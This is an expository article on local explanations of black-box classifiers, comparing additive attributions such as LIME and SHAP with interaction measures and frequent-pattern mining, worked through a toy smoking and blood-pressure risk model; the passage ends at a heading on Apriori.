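# Explaining single predictions of black-box classifiers with interactions found by frequent pattern mining

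## Black-box classifiers, local explanations and frequent patterns

A classifier is a model that takes a record, such as a patient's age, habits and test results, and returns a class, such as "high-risk", usually by computing a probability. Many of the most accurate classifiers, including random forests and neural networks, combine their inputs in ways too complex for a person to see why a particular patient was classified as high-risk. Explanation methods try to supply the reason afterwards, most of them by giving each feature (a column of the data) a number. A smaller group of methods instead describes the prediction by combinations of feature values, such as "smoker and high blood pressure". These methods find the combinations with frequent-itemset mining, a technique that computer scientists developed to discover which goods shoppers buy together. No single standard method covers every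 step from records to explanation. The steps come from data mining, regression with interaction terms and the literature on explaining models.

A black box here is a classifier that a method can query for predictions but whose inner workings it does not use. In *LIME*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar describes being able to put in data points and get predictions as often as you want, with no other information about the model. The term refers to how a method uses the model and has little to do with the model's complexity, so even a one-line formula counts as a black box if the method works only from its outputs.

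A local explanation describes why the model gave one particular instance its prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all instances. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that a feature that is important across the dataset may not matter for an individual case. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that most such methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, not causes. The explanation "smoking raised the predicted risk" therefore describes the classifier's output and doesn't establish how smoking affects health.

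### One number per feature

The two best-known local methods are both additive: they give each feature one number, and the numbers sum to the prediction or to an approximation of it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote the common form down as

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is that feature's number, and $\phi_0$ is a starting value.

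Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many altered copies of the instance, runs each through the black box, and weights each by its closeness to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted predictions. This model is called a surrogate because people interpret it in place of the black box. The altered copies form the neighbourhood, and the surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs there. In the LIME paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. LIME's main weakness is how it defines the neighbourhood. Molnar points out that, for tabular data, LIME draws its samples around the centre of the training data rather than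 around the instance. The software also sets the width of the weighting at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar can find no justification for this value, and a different width can reverse the sign of a feature's effect.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee, explains the difference between the prediction for an instance and a base value, the average prediction over the data. It reveals the instance's feature values one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. In a non-additive model, the size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. This average is the feature's Shapley value, which game theorists use to split a joint payoff among players. The base value and the Shapley values sum exactly to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive attribution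 that has this property, gives absent features zero, and never lowers a feature's value when its contribution grows.

Both methods use a sum of single-feature terms, which has no separate term for an effect that appears only when two features occur together. That effect is instead included in the terms for the individual features. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) notes that users may then conclude that the model evaluates each feature independently.

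Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and explained its output for a two-year-old boy in second class, whose survival probability the model put at 0.96. LIME attributed −0.16 to his age and +0.41 to his sex, while SHAP attributed +0.41 to his age and −0.09 to his sex. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this disagreement alone is weak evidence of an interaction. A third method, Break Down, which adds features in one fixed order, gives stronger evidence. When ticket class was added before age, travelling second class lowered the boy's predicted chance of survival by about 7 percentage points; when age was added first, travelling second class raised it by 48. Only the order changed between the two runs, and order makes no difference in an additive model, so the random forest's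 response to second class must depend on the passenger's age.

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) counted how often features with similar SHAP values act differently. Oh sorted features by whether they act alone in a given prediction or have their effect amplified, replaced, switched off or reversed by the other features. Treating each feature in each prediction as one entry, Oh compared pairs of entries from random forests for four datasets, using pairs whose SHAP values had the same sign and lay within 10% of each other. Depending on the dataset, the two entries acted in different ways in 45% to 57% of these pairs. The scheme is Oh's own, and the count covers only the 812 of 3,360 entries with a clear and noticeable effect, so the share among all entries could be different. One of Oh's cases is close to the example below. In a model of medical-insurance charges,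 the part of smoking's effect that depended on a person's other features averaged about +7,200 dollars for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and about −8,800 dollars for smokers below 30.

*FINCH* (2025) notes that when two features usually occur together, SHAP plots may assign their combined influence to one of them or split it between the two. Naming the combination would at least show the reader that the two belong together.

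### From shopping baskets to interaction terms

The search for combinations goes back to supermarkets, where barcode scanners had made it possible to store the contents of each purchase. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) treats each product as an item and each purchase as a transaction, written as a row of zeros and ones with a 1 for every product bought. A pattern, or itemset, is a set of items, and a transaction contains the pattern if it has a 1 for every item in the set. The support of a pattern is the share of transactions that contain it. If 3 baskets in 10 hold both bread and butter, {bread, butter} has support 0.3. The analyst picks a minimum support, and the algorithm discards every pattern below it.

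Agrawal and colleagues gave two reasons for that threshold. Rare combinations provide little statistical evidence, and a business usually has no interest in them. Only the first reason applies to explaining predictions, because a combination found in few patients may still have decided the prediction for one of them.

These definitions also apply to data other than groceries. An item can be any binary statement about a record, such as "smoker" or "age 40 to 49", and a patient's record takes the place of the basket.

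Statisticians call the same object an interaction term. To let a regression respond to combinations, they add columns that are products of the original columns, such as a column SH alongside S for smoker and H for high blood pressure. Nakagawa, Karasuyama and colleagues (2015) observe in *Safe Feature Pruning for Sparse High-Order Interaction Models* that such a column is easy to interpret when the variables are binary, because it marks that several properties are present together. The product is 1 only when every variable in it is 1, so SH equals 1 exactly when the record contains the pattern {smoker, high blood pressure}, and the average of the column is the pattern's support. Massi, Franco and colleagues (2021) state the general rule in *Learning High-Order Interactions via Targeted Pattern Search* that patterns and interaction terms correspond one to one. An algorithm that lists the frequent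 patterns in a dataset therefore also lists the interaction terms that are nonzero often enough to be worth testing.

A shortlist of this kind is useful because the number of possible terms is very large. For each feature, a term either includes one of its values or leaves the feature out, so Massi and colleagues count $(m+1)^p$ possible terms for $p$ features with $m$ values each. Twenty yes-or-no features give about 3.5 billion terms.

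The terms on the shortlist are only candidates. Shah and Meinshausen (2013), in *Random Intersection Trees*, use "patterns" and "interactions" interchangeably for sets of variables, which is convenient but blurs the difference between a combination's support in the data and whether the model responds to the combination beyond its parts. The two can disagree completely, even in a very small example.

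### A small example

Take an invented classifier with three yes-or-no features: S (smoker), H (high blood pressure) and E (regular exercise). It computes a risk

$$p = 0.1 + 0.1S + 0.1H + 0.4SH - 0.3SHE$$

and labels a person high-risk when $p$ is at least 0.5. Smoking and high blood pressure each add 0.1 on their own. Together they add a further 0.4, of which exercise takes back 0.3. Exercise makes no difference to anyone who lacks either of the other two. The dataset has 1,000 records.

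| Smoker (S) | High blood pressure (H) | Exercise (E) | Records | Risk p | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 80 | 0.7 | high-risk |
| yes | yes | yes | 40 | 0.4 | not high-risk |
| yes | no | no | 90 | 0.2 | not high-risk |
| yes | no | yes | 90 | 0.2 | not high-risk |
| no | yes | no | 100 | 0.2 | not high-risk |
| no | yes | yes | 100 | 0.2 | not high-risk |
| no | no | no | 250 | 0.1 | not high-risk |
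| no | no | yes | 250 | 0.1 | not high-risk |

An explanation method would have access only to the records and the last two columns. The formula is there so that readers can check the method's answers.

A smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise has a risk of $p = 0.7$, compared with 0.1 for a non-smoker without high blood pressure who also does not exercise. If smoking is added first, it raises the risk by 0.1 and high blood pressure then raises it by 0.5; in the other order the two amounts swap. The Shapley values average over the orders and give 0.3 to smoking, 0.3 to high blood pressure and 0 to exercise, which is the same for both people. A different model, $q = 0.1 + 0.3S + 0.3H$, has no interaction but gives the same three values for the smoker. Yet without smoking, this person's risk would be 0.2 under the first model and 0.4 under the second, a difference that the Shapley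 values do not show.

The Shapley values also depend on the reference prediction. Measured against the average prediction over all 1,000 records, 0.198, they become roughly 0.22 for smoking, 0.21 for high blood pressure and 0.07 for not exercising. Neither set of values is wrong. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the reference is one of them. Calling a pattern risky also requires specifying the group of people used for comparison.

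A pattern's frequency can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. The pattern {smoker, high blood pressure} occurs in 120 records, a support of 0.12. The patterns {smoker, exercise} and {high blood pressure, exercise} are more common, with supports of 0.13 and 0.14, though the formula has no term for either pair. The pattern {smoker, high blood pressure, exercise}, which has the −0.3 term, has a support of only 0.04. A minimum support of 0.05 would therefore keep both pairs that have no term and discard the pattern whose term keeps 40 people below the high-risk line.

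### The steps of the approach

Put together, the parts make a procedure of six steps.

1. Make the features binary. Yes-or-no features need no work, but numbers need ranges. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, turn a 60-hour working week into the item "46 to 60 hours", using ranges that the user supplies.

2. Mine the records for patterns that reach the minimum support. Which records to mine is itself a choice: Massi and colleagues search only the rarer class, so that its patterns do not drown in the majority. *CFIRE* (2025) departs further from the basic scheme. Its items are features that a local explanation method marked as important for an instance, so a frequent pattern there is a set of features that often matter together.

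3. Score each pattern as raising or lowering the predicted risk. Massi and colleagues use the odds ratio, which compares the odds of the target class with and without the pattern. They compute it from recorded outcomes, because they want a good predictive model. Explaining a classifier calls for the classifier's own predictions in that place, and those are what Moradi and Samwald use.

4. Select a few patterns. A raw list is full of near-repeats, such as {smoker, high blood pressure} next to the same pair with "no exercise" added, and the highest scores often belong to variants of one combination.

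5. Apply the selection to one instance by keeping the patterns that its record contains. For a smoker with high blood pressure who exercises, these could include the pair that raises the risk and the triple that lowers it again, provided that the triple survived step 2.

6. Check the result against the model. A pattern can have an impressive score only because it tends to occur alongside whatever the classifier really responds to. In the example, a look at the formula settles the matter. With a real black box one has to go back and query it, for instance by changing one item of the pattern in the person's record and seeing whether the prediction moves as the explanation implies.

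## What counts as an interaction between features

People who work with patterns and explanations use "interaction" for three different findings: (1) two items occur together in the data more often than chance would produce, (2) records with a combination of items have a higher or lower outcome than other records, or (3) a model's output for a combination differs from the sum of its parts' effects. Only this third, non-additive difference, the interaction effect, concerns how the model arrives at a prediction. Any of the three can be present without the other two.

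### Co-occurrence, association and non-additive effects

Shopping basket data record only which items were bought together. Shoppers may buy bread and butter together far more often than chance predicts, but the data have no outcome column, so there is no outcome for the pair to affect. Similarly, a classifier can ignore two columns no matter how often their values coincide.

The following example separates association from non-additivity. A dataset has equal numbers of people who neither smoke nor have high blood pressure, who only smoke, who only have high blood pressure, and who smoke and have high blood pressure. Smoking and high blood pressure therefore occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. The table gives the outputs of three invented models for these four groups.

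| Model | Neither | Smoker only | High blood pressure only | Both | "Both" minus the average of the other groups | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Masked | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | −2 |

In the additive model, people with both conditions have by far the highest risk, but each condition adds 0.3 whether or not the other is present. The pattern is therefore a good marker of high risk even though there is no interaction. In the masked model, people with both conditions have a risk of 0.3, which is also the average risk for everyone else, so comparing records that match the pattern with the rest would show no difference. But smoking raises the risk by 0.3 in people with normal blood pressure and lowers it by 0.1 in people with high blood pressure, which is a strong interaction.

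Exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present, is the classic example of an interaction that is hard to find. If the features are smoking and high blood pressure, half of the smokers have an output of 1, and so do half of the non-smokers, so smoking by itself looks useless, as does high blood pressure. A search that first picks promising single features and then combines them would discard both. With a third feature, and an output of 1 whenever an odd number of features is present, even the pairs look useless, because half of the records with any given values of two features have an output of 1.

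Two kinds of method can avoid overlooking an exclusive-or interaction, which disappears when one averages over records. Frequent-pattern mining discards combinations only for being rare, regardless of the outcome. Methods that query the model can detect the interaction because changing one of its features in any single record flips the output.

### Measuring the effect of a combination

To measure an interaction effect, one has to say what "without this feature" means. The usual answer is a baseline: a reference value for every feature, which stands in for the person's own value. Write $v(L)$ for the model's output when the features in the set $L$ have the person's values and all others have their baseline values. The interaction effect of a set $T$ is then

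$$I(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

where the sum runs over all subsets of $T$, including the empty set and $T$ itself, and $|T|$ is the number of features in $T$. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. The alternating signs are the inclusion-exclusion rule. For a pair, one takes the output with both features, subtracts the output with each feature alone, and adds back the baseline output, because the two subtractions removed it twice.

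The smoker in the earlier example has high blood pressure and exercises. The baseline is a non-smoker with normal blood pressure who doesn't exercise. Eight queries to the model are enough to cover every combination of their values for these three features.

| Features with the person's values | Output v | Interaction effect I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.1 |
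| E | 0.1 | 0 |
| S, H | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| S, E | 0.2 | 0 |
| H, E | 0.2 | 0 |
| S, H, E | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The interaction between smoking and high blood pressure is $0.7 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4$. The interaction among all three features is $0.4 - (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2) + (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) - 0.1 = -0.3$. The values in the last column are exactly the coefficients of the hidden formula, $p = 0.1 + 0.1S + 0.1H + 0.4SH - 0.3SHE$.

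Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the main argument for this definition. They require that, for every set of features, the effects of all its subsets sum to the model's output for that set. The Harsanyi dividend is the only measure that meets this condition. The reason is easy to see: the baseline output fixes the effect of the empty set, the outputs for single features then fix the single effects, and so on upwards, with one equation for each unknown. (Their printed formula has $v(S)$ where it needs $v(L)$. Taken literally, it would give zero for every non-empty set.)

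The effects are unique only once the baseline is chosen, so a statement such as "these two features interact by 0.4" is incomplete without it. If we compare the same person with someone who also exercises, exercise no longer distinguishes the two, so the three-way effect disappears and the pair effect of smoking and high blood pressure falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In the exclusive-or model, a person with both features has single effects of +1 and +1 and a pair effect of −2 against an all-zero baseline. Against the average over the four equally sized groups, the single effects are zero and the pair effect is −0.5.

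### What Shapley values do with an interaction

Harsanyi also proved that a feature's Shapley value consists of equal shares of all the interaction effects that the feature takes part in. A pair effect splits in two and a three-way effect in three. For the smoker with high blood pressure who exercises, this gives

$$\phi_S = \phi_H = 0.1 + \frac{0.4}{2} - \frac{0.3}{3} = 0.2, \qquad \phi_E = -\frac{0.3}{3} = -0.1$$

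The three values sum to 0.3, the difference between this person's risk of 0.4 and the baseline risk of 0.1. Exercise lowers the person's risk by 0.3, from 0.7 to 0.4, but its Shapley value is only −0.1. The other −0.2 is split between the values for smoking and high blood pressure, which would each be 0.3 if the person did not exercise. An additive model in which exercise lowers everyone's risk by 0.1 would give the same three values, but here exercise lowers risk only for smokers with high blood pressure, and by 0.3.

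Splitting an interaction's effect equally between features agrees with people's intuition, at least when they have no alternative. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) asked 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. In one version, fever and cough each added 2 points, and having both added another 6. Across twelve such cases, the participants' consensus matched the Shapley values, which here would be 5 for fever and 5 for cough. However, participants could assign points only to single symptoms, so the study could not show whether they would have preferred to assign the 6 points to the combination.

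### Probabilities and log-odds

An interaction effect can also exist on one output scale and be absent on another. Many classifiers add up a score and convert it to a probability at the end. Logistic regression, for example, adds its terms in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.

Suppose that the baseline person has a risk of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that smoking and high blood pressure each triple the odds. Either condition alone gives odds of 1 to 3, a risk of 0.25. Both together give odds of 1 to 1, a risk of 0.5. In log-odds, each condition adds about 1.10 regardless of the other, so the interaction effect is zero. In probabilities, it is $0.5 - 0.25 - 0.25 + 0.1 = +0.1$. The additive model from the first table has no interaction in probabilities but has one of −0.54 in log-odds.

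The right scale depends on the use. A patient who wants to know how many percentage points a combination adds needs the probability scale, while log-odds suit odds ratios, which are often used to score patterns. The choice matters less for some interactions. In the running example, exercise affects only smokers with high blood pressure, and this stays true on any scale that preserves the order of predictions, because such a scale also keeps equal predictions equal. Smoking and high blood pressure still interact in log-odds. Without exercise, the odds for people with both are about four times what the two separate effects would produce.

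Published interaction plots use various scales, and readers can easily miss which one a plot uses. The mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues outputs log-hazards, the logarithm of a death rate relative to a reference. Being male adds about 0.6 on that scale, roughly as much as seven extra years of age. If it added 0.6 at every age, age and sex would not interact on the plotted scale. But men's death rate would be 1.8 times women's at every age, so the gap between the two rates would widen as people grew older.

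### Interaction values for pairs

Lundberg and colleagues turned SHAP's list of numbers into a table with a row and a column for every feature. For each pair they compute the pair effect in every context, meaning every possible set of other features that already have the person's values:

$$v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C)$$

To compute SHAP interaction values, one averages a pair's interaction over all contexts $C$, giving each context size the same total weight, and puts half of the result in each of the pair's two cells in a table. The diagonal holds the main effects, each of which is the feature's SHAP value minus the other cells in its row. The base value plus the sum of all the cells equals the prediction.

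For the person who smokes, has high blood pressure and exercises, the interaction between smoking and high blood pressure is 0.4 in the context without exercise and 0.1 in the context with it, an average of 0.25. The interaction between smoking and exercise is 0 without high blood pressure and −0.3 with it, an average of −0.15, and the average for high blood pressure and exercise is the same. The main effects are 0.15 for smoking, 0.15 for high blood pressure and +0.05 for exercise. Exercise gets a positive main effect, even though it never raises anyone's risk in this model, because the table has no cell for combinations of three features. Half of the −0.3 is assigned to each of the three pairs, for a total of −0.45, and the main effects compensate for the excess. A table of pairs is therefore reliable only where larger combinations contribute little.

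Lundberg and colleagues trained the mortality model on 14,407 participants in a US health survey from the 1970s. The table showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was largest at age 60. Ordinary SHAP values for sex blurred this pattern because being male raised the predicted risk at every age. The table also showed that high blood pressure had a larger effect on predicted risk when it appeared early in life.

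Computing such tables for a black box is slow. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling-based interaction values for their kidney-disease dataset, with 10,745 visits and 333 features, would take more than three years of processor time, compared with almost two days for ordinary Shapley values. Their fast, exact algorithm uses the structure of decision trees, so it cannot be applied to models that one can only query.

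iBreakDown is a less exhaustive approach that Gosiewska and Biecek built on their order-dependent Break Down method. It measures how far the average prediction moves when one feature is set to the person's value, does the same for every pair of features, and subtracts the two single effects from each pair's effect to get their interaction. It then ranks the single features and pairs and adds them to the explanation in that order, so a pair gets its own entry only if its interaction is large.

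For the two-year-old boy on the Titanic, iBreakDown merges age and ticket class into one entry worth +53.5 percentage points, which includes their single effects. The complete explanation has to account for a rise of about 55.6 points, so about 2 points remain for the boy's sex. Sex had contributed −19 points when Break Down added it first. Merging age and class did not remove this dependence on order, because sex interacts with the merged pair. Gosiewska and Biecek concluded from a large benchmark that such local non-additive relationships are frequent. Their finding was an early argument for looking beyond additive explanations, but it does not identify which combination matters in a given case.

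### Grouping features with a statistical test

A complete list of interaction effects is too long to read. For one bike-rental prediction from ten features, nSHAP, a method that gives every subset of features its own value, produced 751 nonzero numbers. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, therefore proposed iSHAP, which divides the features into groups that do not overlap and gives each group a single number. It looks for the division $\Pi$ that minimises

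$$\Big(f(x) - \sum_{G \in \Pi} v(G)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{G \in \Pi} \frac{|G|\,(|G|-1)}{2}$$

Here both $f(x)$ and $v$ are measured relative to the average prediction. The squared term is the error from treating the groups as additive. The other term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every pair of features that share a group. Without it, a single group containing all the features would always be the best choice.

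The number of possible divisions grows faster than exponentially, so iSHAP narrows the search with a statistical test:

1. It generates altered records in which each feature keeps the person's value with probability one half and otherwise takes a value from the data.
2. For each pair of features, it sorts the model's outputs into four piles, according to which of the two features kept the person's value.
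3. It applies Welch's t-test, a comparison of averages that allows for unequal variances, to check whether the average pair effect differs from zero. (Xu and colleagues define the pair effect with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to a two-sided test.)
4. It draws a link between the two features if the test is significant, and considers only groups whose members are connected by links.

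Finally, the method computes Shapley values with the groups as players. It tests all pairs on the same set of altered records, which saves many queries. But 20 features form 190 pairs, so at the 1% significance level about two links would appear by chance even in an additive model. The penalty term then has to keep those wrongly linked features in separate groups.

In synthetic tests, Xu and colleagues built random functions of 4 to 100 variables whose true groups they knew, and asked for 100 explanations in each setting. iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than nSHAP for up to ten variables. Beyond that, nSHAP exceeded its ten-minute limit. The significance test improved iSHAP's F1 score by 47% with a fast greedy search and by 20% with an exhaustive search. The F1 score combines the share of true groups found with the share of reported groups that are true.

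On seven real datasets, Xu and colleagues tested whether explanations could predict the model's output for new records. They made each new record by randomly mixing the features of two real ones, then predicted its output by adding up the contributions from the two explanations. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, while SHAP, LIME and nSHAP reached 0.6 to 0.7. iSHAP gives each group of features a single contribution, so whenever a mixed record split one of these groups, they drew another record. The score therefore excludes records in which interacting features changed separately, and iSHAP cannot predict the output for those.

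Xu and colleagues use a medical example to show why grouping features is useful. A random forest trained on 1,540 hospitalised Covid-19 patients predicted that a 55-year-old with diabetes and hypertension would survive. SHAP counted hypertension as 7.1 percentage points in the patient's favour, which makes little medical sense. iSHAP put age, hypertension and diabetes in one group with a positive interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two illnesses matter less in a patient who is young compared with the rest of the dataset.

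The objective can also miss interactions, as the running example shows. With the all-zero baseline, the smoker with high blood pressure who exercises has a prediction 0.3 above the baseline. The separate effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0 sum to 0.2, which leaves a squared error of only 0.01. Grouping all three features removes this error but adds a penalty of $3\lambda$, or 0.015 at the value of $\lambda$ that Xu and colleagues used in their synthetic tests. iSHAP would therefore keep the features separate and report no interaction, although the model contains interaction effects of +0.4 and −0.3. With the average over the 1,000 records as the baseline, the separate effects sum to 0.209 and the target is 0.202, so grouping has even less error to remove. The interactions are missed because the objective depends only on the total for this one person, in which they nearly cancel.

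### AND and OR interactions

The Harsanyi dividend describes combinations that take effect only when all their features are present. Li and Zhang call these AND interactions. Their example is the phrase "take it easy", whose meaning depends on all three words. Masking any of them removes the effect on the output. Frequent patterns take the same form, since they also require every item to be present.

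Some combinations work differently. In a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", either word is enough to make the review negative. Li and Zhang define an OR interaction for such cases, whose effect appears as soon as any member of the set is present:

$$I^{OR}(T) = -\sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

for non-empty $T$, where $N$ is the set of all features and $N \setminus L$ is what remains after one masks $L$. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two words is present. AND interactions need three terms to express this: +1 for each word and −1 for the pair. A single OR interaction of +1 does the same job. With three interchangeable words it is seven terms against one.

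Li and Zhang use both kinds together and argue that a small set of them can explain a network's output. This matters because an explanation that lists patterns is only useful if the list is short. However, mixing the two kinds loses the uniqueness that was an advantage of the Harsanyi dividend. There are now twice as many unknowns as equations, so many different lists reproduce the outputs equally well. Li and Zhang choose the list with the smallest sum of absolute effects, which tends to make most effects zero. To shorten the list further, they allow a small error in each output and suggest a limit of 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input.

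The list is short partly because of the selection rule, and a different rule could give a different short list. The note summarizes the technique and refers to other papers from the same group for tests on real models. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible masking, which for 20 features means about a million queries per explanation.

### When the sign is reversed

The sign of an interaction effect shows whether two features reinforce or weaken each other, but it is easy to get wrong, as a recent method shows. *Beyond feature attribution* introduced localized case-based feature importance (localized CBFI), which splits a feature's importance in one prediction into a standalone part, G1, and an interaction part, G4. The method "removes" a feature by replacing its value with random values from the data and averaging over 100 draws. For a pair, G4 is the effect of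 removing both features minus the effects of removing each one alone. In the paper, positive values count as synergy and negative ones as suppression.

For a smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise, and with the all-zero baseline, removing smoking lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.2, an effect of 0.5. Removing high blood pressure has the same effect. Removing both lowers the risk to 0.1, an effect of 0.6. The formula therefore gives $0.6 - (0.5 + 0.5) = -0.4$, whereas the usual interaction effect is +0.4. The sign is always reversed, because removing either feature already removes the whole joint effect, so the formula subtracts that effect twice. As a result, two features that reinforce each other get a negative score. If either condition alone were enough for a risk of 0.7, removing one would change nothing and removing both would lower the risk by 0.6. The formula would then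 give +0.6, wrongly indicating synergy between two conditions that duplicate each other.

Under the printed formula, positive values therefore indicate substitution and negative values indicate reinforcement. The signs in the published results are less clear. For the test function $y = 2x_1 - 5x_1x_2$, *Beyond feature attribution* reports a negative G4, as expected for a suppressor, but the printed formula gives +5 when both variables are 1 and the baseline is zero. The experiments may have used the conventional sign, but the reported values cannot confirm this because the sign also depends on where an instance lies relative to the average.

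The paper's most striking number is unaffected because it uses absolute values. On data from $y = x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$ plus noise, G4 was 1,953 times larger for the interacting features than for the additive ones, while the ratio for SHAP interaction values was 42. The G4 ratio comes from a single simple function, and its denominator is 0.0006, so a tiny change in the noise would change it greatly.

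*Actionable CBFI* (Oh, 2026) uses the same arrangement of terms in a method for advising people how to change an unfavourable prediction. It scores a pair of features as the improvement from changing both minus the improvements from changing each one alone, which again gives −0.4 for the smoker. The paper nonetheless presents positive scores as amplification, with smoking and body-mass index as the example. This mismatch has limited effect because the method uses absolute values to choose which features to change and in what order to try them.

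In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh uses the conventional sign and retracts several earlier interpretations, but does not mention the reversed formula. One retracted interpretation was that smoking had almost no standalone effect in the medical-insurance model, a result of counting a standalone effect only when the feature alone matched the full model's accuracy. Under the new definition, the standalone effect for smokers is about 18,800 dollars. Oh also no longer claims superiority for the method. In a test with five interacting pairs hidden among 10 to 50 features, localized CBFI recovered 71% to 77% of the pairs, while two methods based on Shapley interactions recovered 79% to 83%.

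Even when its sign is right, a single number for a pair of features doesn't show how they interact. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each present in half of the records, independently of each other, and average predictions serve as the baseline. If the model outputs 1 when at least one feature is present, a record with both has a pair effect of $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.75 = -0.25$. If it outputs 1 only when both are present, a record with only the first has a pair effect of $0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0.25 = -0.25$. The second feature makes the first redundant in the OR model, while its absence cancels the first feature's effect in the AND model. To distinguish these cases, Oh also looks at the second feature's effect by itself, which is +0.25 in the OR model and −0.25 in the AND model.

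## Turning features into items and mining the frequent combinations

The calculations so far started from a given combination. Frequent-pattern mining searches for combinations worth scoring, but it needs binary data, and "binary" has two meanings in the literature on explanations.

### Items and masks

An item such as "smoker" is either true or false for each record in the dataset. A mask is a row of zeros and ones that a method generates to query the model about one instance. A 1 keeps a feature's actual value and a 0 removes it. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use masks in *SPEX* to explain the outputs of language models. In one of their examples, the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking the word "never" changes the model's output from positive to negative.

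The meaning of a 1 in a mask depends on the person. In the smoking column, it means "smoker" for a smoker and "non-smoker" for a non-smoker. Interactions found with masks therefore describe one instance, and an analyst has to translate them back into items before comparing two people. Support is also meaningful only for items. If a method keeps each feature with probability one half, every pair of features appears in about a quarter of the masks, regardless of the patients' data.

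Massi and colleagues turn categories into items by giving each level of a feature its own column, known as a dummy variable. Their formula $(m+1)^p$ gives 27 patterns for the three two-level features of the running example, counting the empty one.

### Cut points

Numerical features need cut points, and moving one changes which patterns exist. Suppose the dataset recorded exercise in hours per week, and the classifier counted two hours or more as regular exercise. Of the 40 smokers with high blood pressure who exercise regularly, 25 do less than four hours and 15 do four or more.

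Narrow bands can split a combination into patterns too rare to meet the minimum support. For example, the bands "under two", "two to four" and "four or more" split the protective combination into two patterns with supports of 0.025 and 0.015. Wide bands can group people with different risks. With a single cut at four hours, the pattern {smoker, high blood pressure, under four hours} has 105 records, enough to pass a minimum support of 10%, but it combines 80 people whose risk is 0.7 with 25 whose risk is 0.4.

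The choice of cut point can matter just as much in real data. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction*, extracted rules from a diabetes model using HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. A decision tree put the cut at 6.35, and its rule covered 14,501 training records, of which the model predicted diabetes for 51.5%. Their own method, AMORE, put the cut at 6.64, and its rule covered only 2,736 records, of which the model predicted diabetes for 99.3%.

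Chen and colleagues also object to choosing cut points one feature at a time, because this treats the features as independent. A model's prediction might change at a blood pressure of 140 for a young smoker but at 160 for an older non-smoker, so no single cut point would suit both.

As a partial solution, Shah and Meinshausen suggest using several thresholds for each feature and making an item of each, such as "at least two hours" and "at least four hours". These items overlap, so the broad pattern keeps all 40 of its records while the narrow one is still available. The drawbacks are a longer list of items and many near-duplicate patterns.

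### Items for absence

Basket data contain an item for each product bought but no items for products not bought. This suits a supermarket, where almost every basket lacks almost every product and patterns of absences would far outnumber the rest. In a patient's record, however, "does not exercise" can matter as much as "exercises".

With items only for S, H and E, no pattern in the running example covers exactly the 80 people whom the classifier labels high-risk. The closest is {smoker, high blood pressure}, which covers 120 people, 40 of them not labeled high-risk. Adding an item $\bar{E}$ for "does not exercise" allows the pattern {S, H, $\bar{E}$}, which covers only those 80 people.

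A regression has no such need for absence items. Since $\bar{E} = 1 - E$, the same classifier can be written as

$$p = 0.1 + 0.1S + 0.1H + 0.1SH + 0.3SH\bar{E}$$

The protective effect of exercise has become a harmful effect of not exercising, and the predictions are the same for everyone. But a mining algorithm evaluates each pattern separately, so it can't derive {S, H, $\bar{E}$} from terms it never evaluates together. Massi and colleagues avoid this problem by including a dummy variable for level zero.

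Absence items make the search much larger. With twenty yes-or-no features, they raise the number of possible patterns from about a million to 3.5 billion.

### Apriori

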